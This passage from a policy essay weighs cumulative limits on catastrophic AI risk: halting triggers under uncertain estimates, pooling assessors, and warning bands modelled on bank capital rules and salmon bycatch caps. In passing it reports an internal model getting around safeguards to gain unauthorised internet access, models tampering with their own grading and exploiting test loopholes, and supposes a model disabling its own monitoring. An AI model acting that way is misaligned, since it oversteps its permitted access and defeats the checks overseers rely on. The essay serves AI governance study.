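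In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) starts from the same short lead but reaches the opposite conclusion. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years to make the risk very small. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much a year or two can reduce the risk.

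Another objection is that the risk figures are too uncertain to justify a binding limit. If assessors had overstated every entry in the ledger by a factor of two, the developer would have room for nine more training runs, not counting the risk from use; if they had understated every entry by as much, the allowance would have run out long ago. A company told to cancel a generation of models on such evidence would have good grounds to complain. But an official who decides case by case also has to estimate how dangerous the next model is, and leaving that estimate unstated makes the decision harder to check without making it better informed.

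I think the better argument for judgment is that people can react to things a ledger leaves out.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. If a cumulative allowance were the only rule, a developer with plenty left could have continued training after such an incident. A cumulative limit can also be too strict. Two developers might plan equally safe and useful models, but only the one that had taken more risk in the past would have to stop. The OpenAI case supports giving someone the power to halt training before the allowance runs out, but it doesn't show that anyone should be able to continue past the limit.

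### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. He would rely on product liability instead of official approval of models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but also distrusts Anthropic, noting that it is winning the race it wants to slow. He doubts that the industry should police itself.

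Regulatory capture usually burdens small competitors, which these principles would mostly spare. But the principles could still protect the leader, because if an agency blocked everyone's next model, the company with the best existing one would stay ahead. Anthropic has since done part of what Sacks dared it to do by delaying its next model by at least six weeks, which is a modest but real sacrifice.

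The charge also applies more strongly to case-by-case decisions than to a fixed total. Companies can lobby over risk estimates under either system, but they have more to lobby for when an agency has wide discretion. Amodei proposes to address this by requiring a defined administrative process. He also wants liability alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is not enough on its own. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and even a lesser catastrophe could cost more than the responsible company could pay.

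### Rules and discretion

Critics who want a stopping point fear that case-by-case decisions will always favour one more step. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose a government would accept a total risk of up to 10 percent for AI that cures most diseases. Experts tell it that the next generation, with a 5 percent risk, will be enough. That generation falls short, and the experts say the same about the one after it. Each time, the government approves because the new risk is only 5 percent and it would accept 10 percent for the cures. After four generations it has taken a total risk of 18.5 percent, which it would have refused at the start. An allowance of 10 percent would have permitted only two generations.

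Economists use the term time inconsistency for a related problem, in which a plan that seems right in advance no longer seems right when it is time to carry it out. By the time a halt is due, the earlier risks have passed, customers are waiting and a rival is close. A binding rule is meant to take the decision away from people in that position.

A movable limit has the same weakness. In an essay quoted by Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, but Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman don't say who would enforce them. Companies under pressure to release a model may too readily decide that it is safe to raise the limits.

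A fixed rule will sometimes stop a generation of models that was worth its risk. Governments could at least correct that mistake by restarting development, whereas an extinction would be permanent.

### Comparison with a generous allowance

Amodei's approach may resemble an allowance set so high that it rarely matters. Under a limit of 20 percent, or a cumulative hazard of 0.223, the ledger's developer, having already used 0.048, could train a new generation every six months for about 11 years if the risks stayed the same. But if each generation were twice as risky to train as the last, the fifth would push the total over the limit after about two years. The two approaches differ in the following cases.

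| Situation | 20 percent allowance | Amodei's fifth principle |
|---|---|---|
| The next model lacks matching safeguards, but most of the allowance remains | Training may continue | The agency blocks the model |
| Every model has safeguards judged adequate, but small risks have added up to 20 percent | Training stops | Training may continue |
| Risk rises sharply and tests detect it | Training stops when the total is reached | The agency can block the model earlier |
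| Risk rises sharply and tests miss it | Training may continue | Training may continue |

A government could combine capability thresholds for individual models with a generous limit on total risk as a backstop. Amodei seems to have little reason to object. He writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", and in that case the total would never reach 20 percent. His best reply would be that mistaken estimates might trigger a halt anyway.

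### What evidence would make them stop

Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely, but he has given no test for deciding this. Since 2023, faster AI self-improvement and one alarming incident have persuaded him to slow down, which gives some idea of what might persuade him to stop. If another swarm attacked outside systems after a year or two of slower development, and alignment had not improved, that would undermine his belief that extra time can solve the problem. A verified halt in China would remove his concern about rivals, but not his other reasons to continue.

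Bostrom's model supports never launching if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it. Years of well-funded work with no measurable fall in dangerous behaviour would be evidence of that. Product liability, which Sacks prefers, has no equivalent stopping point, because courts generally award damages only after someone has suffered harm.

Amodei could make his condition checkable by committing to a test in advance. For example, Anthropic might promise to stop training more capable models if outside evaluators found that its models still tampered with their own grading as often as they had a year earlier. That would also be an automatic halt, but one triggered by observed behaviour instead of an estimated probability of catastrophe.

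## How to declare exhaustion when risk estimates are uncertain

The example ledger lists the hazard spent so far as a single figure, 0.0480. In practice that figure would be an estimate with a wide range around it, so a halting rule has to specify which point in the range to compare with the allowance. Depending on the choice, the same evidence can mean that the allowance is half used or exceeded threefold.

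Suppose that 0.048 is the mean of a lognormal distribution, a common way to describe a positive quantity that people know only to within some factor. Suppose also that its standard deviation is a factor of three, which gives about a two-in-three chance that the true total lies between a third of the median and three times the median. In symbols, σ = ln 3, or about 1.10, and

median = mean × e^(−σ²/2) = 0.048 × 0.547 = 0.0263

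The median is well below the mean because the total can't be less than zero but could be many times higher than expected. The 95th percentile, which the true total has a 5 percent chance of exceeding, is the median × e^(1.645σ), or 0.160.

| Reading of the same estimate | Cumulative hazard | Share of the allowance used |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0263 | 51 percent |
| Mean | 0.0480 | 94 percent |
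| 95th percentile | 0.1600 | 312 percent |

On these assumptions, there is a 27 percent chance that the allowance of 0.0513 has already run out.

### Choosing a trigger

A rule could declare exhaustion when the median, mean or 95th percentile of estimated cumulative risk reaches the allowance. It could also set a probability threshold and require a halt once the chance that the allowance has run out exceeds that threshold. A 50 percent threshold is equivalent to the median rule, and a 5 percent threshold to the 95th percentile rule. Carbon budgets involve a similar choice of probability.

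The median rule does not reflect how far the risk could exceed the median. When the median reaches the allowance of 0.0513, the mean is 0.0938, which is 83 percent over the allowance. Suppose instead that the mean is at 94 percent of the allowance, and assessors lose confidence in their methods and widen the spread from a factor of three to a factor of ten without changing the median. The mean rises to 725 percent of the allowance, but the median rule gives the same answer.

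The mean is the natural choice for a society that wants to limit its overall chance of catastrophe, because that chance is close to the mean when hazards are small. But the mean depends heavily on cases nobody can check. In the ledger, the 27 percent of cases in which the allowance has run out contribute 69 percent of the mean. Two assessors who agree about all the likely cases can therefore still disagree about whether to halt.

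Under the 95th percentile rule, the developer would have had to stop when the mean was only 0.0154, or 30 percent of the allowance. This is close to setting a much smaller allowance, and the rule's supporters should justify it as such.

The right probability for a trigger depends on the cost of each error. If p is the chance that the allowance has run out, halting is the better choice when

p × (cost of halting too late) > (1 − p) × (cost of halting too early)

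When the probability that the allowance has run out is 27 percent, the developer should halt if halting too late is at least 2.7 times as bad as halting too early. A 5 percent trigger makes sense if halting too late is 19 times as bad, and the median rule, which triggers at 50 percent, makes sense if the two errors are equally bad.

Halting too early or too late could be a large error. If the true total is at the median and the next generation of models is also safer than assessors think, a halt today would give up seven more generations that the allowance would cover, not counting the risk from use. If the true total is at the 95th percentile, the developer has already run a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the next generation would add 0.020 to the total instead of 0.0060. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, call the general problem an "evidence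 dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The formula treats a tiny overrun as just as bad as a huge one, whereas the mean gives larger overruns more weight. This is another reason to prefer the mean if assessors can agree on the spread.

### How far real estimates differ

The ledger's standard deviation, a factor of three, may be too small. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent is 27 times the 5 percent at the low end of the surveys of AI researchers when both are converted to hazard, a difference of three standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different events and periods, and the group chose 75 percent only for illustration.

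Forecasters who work together also disagree about timing. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. They warn that companies may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have reached this one.

The best-documented disagreement is between Anthropic and METR, an independent evaluator, over Anthropic's risk reports. They mostly agree on the conclusions but disagree about whether the evidence supports them. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development (R&D) and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's case inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests, and would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

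Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

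In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

That threshold was a doubling of the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied its internal data. They estimated that scores on a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers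 gave 1.4.

The choice of data mattered as much as the method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. Internal models make the acceleration much clearer. One well-known safety researcher had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from the new assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Within a week, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, but cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models.

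Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Even the people who saw all of the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

This dispute was about the speed of progress, which people can measure. Estimating a probability of catastrophe requires further steps, and neither side published such an estimate. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Of its four lines of evidence, two make this "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely".

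Suppose someone starts from even odds and takes these words to mean 20 and 35 percent. Together, the four lines of evidence reduce the chance to 1.8 percent if they are independent, but only to 20 percent if they all reflect the same underlying evidence. An assessor filling in a ledger would have to choose between these figures, which differ elevenfold, and then estimate how often such misalignment leads to catastrophe.

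### Whether an estimate should decide anything

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that developers should use risk estimates to inform decisions, but not yet to determine them. They compare risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, with the capability thresholds that most developers use. In principle, risk thresholds are better because they limit what people care about. They also make it harder for a company to persuade itself afterwards that the risk it took was acceptable.

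Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a strict limit rewards anyone who can produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. If risk estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would give them a more direct role.

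Later work has not met that condition for catastrophic risk. Banerjee and Raju offer a method for continually estimating a deployed system's risk and keeping it within a limit, with mathematical guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions. The method infers risk from the system's behaviour without observing the probability of harm, and people still have to supply the scale of harm and the limits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control, and that the risk is hard to bound even over a few months. A cumulative allowance may have to cover many years.

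If risk estimates only inform decisions, a company can always find another consideration that outweighs them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can hardly examine it. All twelve companies in the assessment scored below 25 percent on defining their tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning.

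A compromise would be to use risk estimates early to choose observable triggers, and then make those triggers binding. This goes somewhat beyond what Koessler and colleagues recommend, because they would not let a strict rule depend on risk estimates even indirectly. But it means that people don't have to agree on the chance of catastrophe on the day a halt is due.

### Measurable proxies

The framework by Campos and colleagues pairs test scores with required safeguards. Stelling and colleagues would add a safety margin to the scores, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

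Such pairs do not add up risk over time, but a rule could do so by attaching a monthly risk charge to each level of capability. In the ledger, for example, models might be charged 0.0001, 0.0003 or 0.0010 a month depending on their scores. Assessors would set the charges in advance, so later disputes would be about test results. If a new model reached the top level, the remaining allowance of 0.0033 would last just over three months. The charges would still be guesses, but every developer would use the same ones.

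Proxies are only as reliable as the tests behind them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic kept its rating for automated R&D at "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests. Cotra worries that training may only teach models to do well on alignment tests. A saturated or compromised test should therefore count as missing evidence, and the rule has to specify who bears the consequences when evidence is missing.

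### Burden of proof and default dates

METR's review of the February report shows how much the burden of proof matters. METR agreed that the risk was very low, so Anthropic would have passed if a regulator had asked for the best overall estimate, but it would have failed if the regulator had required it to prove this with its own evidence. Both outcomes would have been the same under the October review.

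Developers hold most of the evidence, which is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on them. The AI Futures Project suggests that they share details of safety incidents, their use of computing power, and whether they trained their models to appear safer than they are. But if no current method can prove that a frontier model is safe, a strict burden of proof would have the same effect as a full halt.

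Under a milder rule, assessors would record a higher risk estimate when a developer provides no evidence. If the developer in the ledger offered none about its next generation, they would record the 95th percentile, 0.020, rather than the mean, 0.0060. Good evidence could bring the entry down towards the mean, or show that even the mean was too low. Assessors should use the 95th percentile only where evidence is missing, because adding up the 95th percentiles of many entries exaggerates the total unless all the estimates err in the same direction.

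Evidence also goes out of date. Anthropic's August report covered its models only up to mid-July, and METR's review of the R&D section appeared almost four months after that cutoff. During such a delay, the models in use would have consumed a third of the allowance remaining in the ledger, even if the developer trained nothing new.

A default date would deal with evidence that arrives late or never. Each risk estimate might be valid for six months, after which the allowance would count as exhausted unless assessors had approved a new estimate. MIRI's draft treaty applies the same principle to chips, which owners must switch off if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. A default date would give the developer a strong reason to cooperate quickly. But a slow assessor could cause a halt, so the rule might allow one short extension if the developer had handed over everything on time.

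### Pooling independent assessors

Several assessors can produce a better estimate than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three assessors each have an error of a factor of three. If their errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of their estimates reduces the spread to a factor of 1.9. With the median unchanged, the mean falls from 94 to 63 percent of the allowance, and the chance that the allowance has run out falls from 27 to about 15 percent. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the spread falls only to a factor of 2.5.

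Evaluators who rely on the same company data and tests are likely to make the same errors. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, one evaluator assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. This makes it easier to compare the companies, but a flaw in the evaluator's method could affect all four results.

Assessors may also depend on the company they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, and that it has too few people and no authority beyond what Anthropic could revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. These ties are a reason to include assessors who lack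 them, though they do not show that METR's findings are wrong.

Whether the allowance counts as exhausted can depend on how the estimates are pooled. Suppose three assessors put the hazard spent so far at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. Their average is 0.08, or 156 percent of the allowance, but their median is 0.03, or 58 percent. Their geometric mean is 0.039, or 76 percent. Using the median protects against pressure on a single assessor, as in the earlier example of the defensive model, but it also means ignoring an assessor who has noticed a danger the others missed. Assessors should at least have to explain such a large gap before anyone pools their numbers.

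A regulator could give more weight to assessors with good track records. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but assessors could also predict things that soon become known, such as the next model's test scores or the number of serious incidents in the next six months. Accuracy on these predictions does not guarantee accuracy about catastrophe, but an assessor who often gets them wrong deserves less trust on catastrophic risk.

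### Shading estimates near the limit

A developer gains more from a slightly lower estimate as the total approaches the allowance. With mean estimates, the next generation in the ledger would bring the total to 0.0540, about 5 percent over the allowance. If the developer persuaded assessors to lower every entry by 5 percent, the run would fit. Nobody could detect such a small change in estimates that are uncertain by a factor of three.

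Anthropic's August report shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the public version, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two. This does not show that Anthropic shaded its estimate, since an honest estimate can also fall just below a limit.

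Assessors could estimate each model's hazard without knowing how much of the allowance is left, which would make it harder to shade their estimates. A regulator could also fix the trigger, the spread and the pooling method while most of the allowance remains, before anyone knows which choice would favour which company. Past entries would still need correcting, but if a correction lowered them enough to make room for a planned training run, the rules could require a second team to reproduce the correction before the run began.

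## Tightening limits in steps or stopping at a single line

Under a single-line rule, a developer with even 0.0001 of its allowance left may carry on as before, and must stop only when nothing is left. Warning bands impose duties earlier. Each band covers a range of remaining allowance, and the duties get heavier from one band to the next as the allowance shrinks. A scheme with bands still needs a final line at which the developer must stop, so the two designs differ only in what happens before that line.

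Bands work better than a single line when estimates are uncertain, because mistakes do less harm. If assessors wrongly place a developer in the first band, it spends time on reports, whereas a mistaken halt makes it lose a generation of models. Lighter duties are therefore worth imposing at a lower probability that the allowance has run out. A regulator might demand extra reports at 5 percent, ban new training at 25 percent and order a halt at 50 percent. In the example ledger, the probability is 27 percent under the spread assumed earlier, so the developer would already be barred from new training. A single line at 50 percent would not yet require anything of it.

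### Capital bands for banks

American bank regulators sort banks into bands by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Congress created this system, called Prompt Corrective Action, in 1991, during a long crisis in which about 2,900 banks and savings institutions closed or needed financial help. Critics blamed regulators for giving failing banks too much time.

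The ratios for national banks come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), a rule issued by their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Most of the duties are in the U.S. Code. The table shows two of the ratios. A bank that misses any one ratio drops to the lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | Main duties |
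|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 percent or more | 5 percent or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 percent or more | 4 percent or more | No deposits through brokers without a waiver |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 percent | Below 4 percent | Submit a restoration plan within 45 days; limit growth; get approval for acquisitions, branches and new lines of business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 percent | Below 3 percent | Usually raise capital or merge; pay no executive bonuses without approval |
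| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | 2 percent or less, on a slightly broader measure of capital | Closure, generally within 90 days |

The closing deadline has exceptions, but each one expires. A bank's supervisor can take a different action if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees and the supervisor records why that action would work better. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. If the bank's capital is still critically low in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached that level, the supervisor must close the bank unless the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable and it meets several financial tests.

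### Whether the bands worked after 2008

The financial crisis was the system's first serious test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve found that regulators had mostly followed the rules. Regulators closed 105 of the 117 critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days, and the other 12 within 129 days. They told the reviewers that the deadline gave them a "bright line" that bank officials easily understood.

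The earlier bands had much less effect. Of the 489 banks that fell below the minimum between January 2006 and March 2010, 291 had failed by the end of 2010. Among 108 failed banks, only 22 passed through all three lower bands, and 20 dropped straight from adequate capital or better to the lowest band. The median failed bank fell below the minimum 107 days before it failed. A bank generally has 45 days to write a restoration plan and its regulator has 60 days to review it, for a total of 105 days. Many banks therefore failed before a plan could have helped.

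Capital is a late signal, because a bank's reported capital stays high until the bank admits its loans have gone bad. Examiners had given the median failed bank a poor rating 275 days before it failed. Half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst rating had to make material corrections to their financial reports, which generally lowered their capital. When the FDIC had outside advisers value failed banks' assets, the valuations were a median of 36 percent below the banks' own figures. A risk ledger could mislead in the same way if a developer's estimates stayed low until outsiders examined its models.

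GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, was more critical. All 270 banks that entered the lower bands and then failed cost the insurance fund money. The fund's median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for 25 banks that failed without entering those bands. After adjusting for the banks' condition, the auditors found that losses were one to three percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the bands, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

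Comparisons of failed banks leave out any bank that stayed healthy because of the bands. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the rules require, to stay clear of the triggers. This may be the system's main benefit, though neither review measured it. AI developers might likewise leave some of their allowance unused if the first band's restrictions were unpleasant enough.

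Both reviews suggested adding earlier triggers, such as a rise in bad loans. Regulators could already treat a bank as if it were one category lower because of unsafe practices, but in the period the inspectors general studied, only the OCC used this power, and only twice. Using it requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which takes time. According to Banking Dive, a later GAO report still urged the Federal Reserve to act before a bank's finances deteriorate.

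### The cap on salmon in the Bering Sea

Boats fishing for pollock in the Bering Sea accidentally catch Chinook salmon, which many communities in western Alaska depend on for food and income. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Chinook Salmon Bycatch Management in the Bering Sea Pollock Fishery* (2010) sets a hard cap of 60,000 Chinook a year, divided among groups within the fleet and between two seasons. A group that reaches its share must stop fishing for pollock for the rest of the season, even if it has not caught its full pollock quota. The penalty is severe because the fishery is so valuable, with a catch worth more than $1.4 billion wholesale in 2008.

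The rule also has one step below the cap, a lower figure of 47,591 salmon divided among the sectors of the fleet. A sector that exceeds its share of this figure in three years out of seven permanently loses its share of the 60,000 cap and is held to the lower share. Boats must also either join an approved plan that rewards them for avoiding salmon at all times or fish under a smaller limit.

Earlier limits were less strict. From 1995, certain areas closed to trawling once the fleet had caught 48,000 salmon, and in 2000 the agency lowered the trigger to 29,000. It later exempted boats that joined a scheme for sharing information about salmon. In 2007, with the exemption in effect, the fleet caught about 122,000 Chinook, the most on record. The National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that these measures set no effective upper limit on the catch.

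The information scheme did change how boats fished. Boats report salmon catches to each other in real time, and the scheme's managers close areas where catches are high. Boats with worse records face larger closures, which the fleet enforces through private contracts. *Bering Sea Salmon Bycatch* (2019) reports that crews also fit their nets with excluders, devices that let salmon escape.

The salmon catch fell to 20,559 in 2008 and 12,414 in 2009, before the hard cap took effect, so the cap should not get all the credit for the decline. The agency did not know why the catch fell. There may have been fewer salmon in the area, and boats may also have avoided them better. The clearest evidence for a hard cap is from 2007, when a scheme with good incentives but no hard limit failed to prevent a record catch.

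Officials have kept revising the programme. NOAA Fisheries' *Chinook Salmon Bycatch Management in Alaska* describes a broader avoidance programme that began in 2016. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Notice of Council Action* (February 2026) recommended a separate limit of 45,000 chum salmon from western Alaska.

### Rushing to use what is left

A single line gives developers a reason to hurry. Suppose two developers share the ledger's remaining 0.0033, and each plans a training run that would add 0.0020. Only one run fits, so whoever starts first gets to train. A developer that spends six months making its run safer may lose the allowance to its rival. Suppose instead that each had its own share, as parts of the pollock fleet do. With 0.00165 each, neither run would fit until its developer had made it about 18 percent less hazardous, and neither developer could take the other's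 share.

Separate shares don't remove the pressure entirely, because a developer's own models keep using up its allowance. In the original one-developer ledger, a run that added 0.0030 would fit today but not in two months.

A developer about to lose the right to train might also try one last risky run. In the 1980s, banks with little capital left had a strong incentive to gamble in this way, because their owners would keep any gains and the insurance fund would bear the losses. The growth limits on undercapitalised banks are meant to prevent such gambles, and the inspectors general thought the limits had helped.

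Bands weaken the incentive to rush by making the last part of the allowance less valuable. But they also create several thresholds instead of one, and a developer may hurry to start a run before crossing the next one. If the second band bans training, for example, the rush will come at the end of the first. A regulator can reduce this by judging each proposed run by the band the developer would be in afterward, rather than the band it is in when it applies.

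### Relabelling and renegotiating

Developers can also dispute each threshold between bands. A developer just inside a stricter band can argue that a training run is maintenance, argue that assessors overcounted last year's risk, or ask for the threshold to be moved. Each request may look minor, which makes it easier to grant than a request to cancel a halt.

The bank rules lost their earliest trigger in this way. In 1991, GAO proposed a first tripwire based on unsafe practices at apparently healthy banks. Regulators worried that it would limit their discretion, and that they couldn't measure things like the quality of management. Congress at first required numerical standards for banks' assets and earnings as well as their capital. In 1994, after concerns about the burden on banks, it dropped that requirement, and regulators chose to issue guidelines instead of binding rules. Regulators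 then rarely used the guidelines. Between January 2006 and March 2010, the OCC applied this part of the law to 21 banks, and the FDIC started action under it only twice.

AI companies write their own limits and can change them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear justification. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A band that only required a company to consider slowing down would have little effect.

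Delaying any loosening would help, though tighter limits could apply at once. If a wider band or a lighter duty took effect only a year after the regulator announced it, the ledger's developer would gain nothing by asking for one now, because its models would use up the remaining allowance in 11 months.

### Slowing down just enough

A limit can also tighten continuously. Under the ceiling rule that Gan analyses, a developer works at full speed while its monthly hazard is below a set level. Once the hazard reaches that level, the developer slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. To enforce this rule, outside assessors have to estimate the hazard, whereas rules on the use of computing power need only an audit of what the chips are doing.

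On Gan's definitions, the monthly hazard is

(a + b × v) × e^(−S)

where a is the monthly state risk, b is the step risk of one generation of models, v is the number of generations per month and S is the protection gained from safety research. With a ceiling of c, the fastest pace allowed is

v = (c × e^S − a) ÷ b

In the ledger, a is 0.0003 and b is 0.0060. S counts only protection gained from now on, so it starts at zero. A ceiling of 0.0008 leaves 0.0005 a month for step risk, enough for one generation a year. If safety research halves both kinds of hazard, the developer can build a generation every 4.6 months. If the ceiling were below 0.0003, the developer could not comply even by stopping all training, because the existing models alone would exceed it.

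Like any monthly cap, this ceiling does not limit the total. At 0.0008 a month, the remaining 0.0033 would last just over four months, about eight months less than the developer needs to finish the new generation. A regulator could instead shrink the ceiling along with the allowance, for example by setting it each month at one-eleventh of what remains. The allowance would then never quite run out. But the ceiling would start at 0.0003, which the models in use already take up, leaving no room for training. The developer would also have to halve the hazard from these models every 7.6 months, the same rate that a permanent freeze requires.

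Gan also cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) in favour of adjustable limits. A regulator can't know in advance how people will learn about a new technology's dangers, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case. They find that it is an adaptive speed limit, which changes as people learn more. This is a good argument against fixing the pace of AI development years ahead, but it does not settle how much total risk to allow.

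### Three bands for the example ledger

The scheme below is an illustration. Its triggers are the amounts of allowance that today's models would use up in nine, six and three months.

| Band | Trigger (allowance remaining) | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | Submit a plan within 45 days for staying within the allowance; accept monthly outside estimates; do not expand the use of existing models |
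| 2 | 0.0018 | Stop all training that raises capability; cut the hazard from models in use to 0.0002 a month |
| 3 | 0.0009 | Cut that hazard to 0.0001 a month; prepare to carry out the halting rule |
| Exhaustion | 0 | Carry out the halting rule |

With 0.0033 left, the developer is not yet in any band. If it trains nothing, it enters band 1 after two months and band 2 after five. The cuts in hazard then slow the decline, so it enters band 3 after 9.5 months and uses up the allowance after 18.5. The allowance would last 11 months without the bands, or 33 if the developer cut the hazard to 0.0001 today.

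The bands also have to be wide enough for the duties to take effect. If each cut takes three months to carry out, the developer will have passed through the whole of band 2 before the first cut has any effect, and the allowance will last only 14 months. The minimum width of a band is therefore

monthly hazard × months needed to carry out its duty

Many of the banks that failed after 2008 had too little time for the same reason.

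Triggers based only on the remaining allowance would also repeat the banks' problem with late signals. A serious incident, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, could move a developer down one band immediately, with a hearing afterwards. If the incident turned out to be harmless, the developer would lose a few weeks.

### Why training needs approval in advance

The three bands would not stop the next training run in the ledger. With 0.0033 of the allowance left, the developer has no duties yet. The run uses 0.0060, taking the balance past all three triggers to 0.0027 below zero. The assessors update the ledger only after the developer has taken the risk, so the duties begin too late to prevent it.

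The run would use up about 12 percent of the allowance, which is like catching 7,000 of the 60,000 permitted salmon in a single haul. Fishing crews rarely face a step this large. Bands and running totals work well for risk that builds up in small amounts, such as the risk from models in use, but less well for a single large step. Gan's ceiling has the same limitation, because it assumes a developer can always go a little slower.

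Banking law has a better model for large steps. Under the U.S. Code, a bank may not pay a dividend if the payment would leave it undercapitalised. The test looks at the bank's position after the payment, and the bank has to apply it beforehand. A rule for AI could require a developer to show, before training begins, that the run would leave enough allowance:

allowance remaining − hazard of the run − hazard from use until the next review ≥ required reserve

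Even if assessors ignore the hazard from use, the planned run would leave no reserve and fail this test. To leave the developer at the edge of band 1, the run would have to be 90 percent less hazardous, adding only 0.0006. If the regulator required a reserve of only 0.0009, the edge of band 3, the run would have to be 60 percent less hazardous.

This test moves the effective limit on training much earlier. A run that adds 0.0060 and must leave 0.0027 needs a balance of at least 0.0087, so it could be approved only until the developer had used 83 percent of its allowance. If assessors charged the run at its 95th percentile, 0.020, because the developer had offered no evidence about it, the limit would fall to 56 percent. Developers would complain that nearly half of the allowance was then unavailable for training, but they could recover some of it by producing better evidence.

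Very wide bands could replace approval. If each band were at least 0.0060 wide, a run of that size could cross at most one trigger beyond its starting point, but the three bands would take up 35 percent of the allowance. They would also fail as soon as a generation was riskier than the last.

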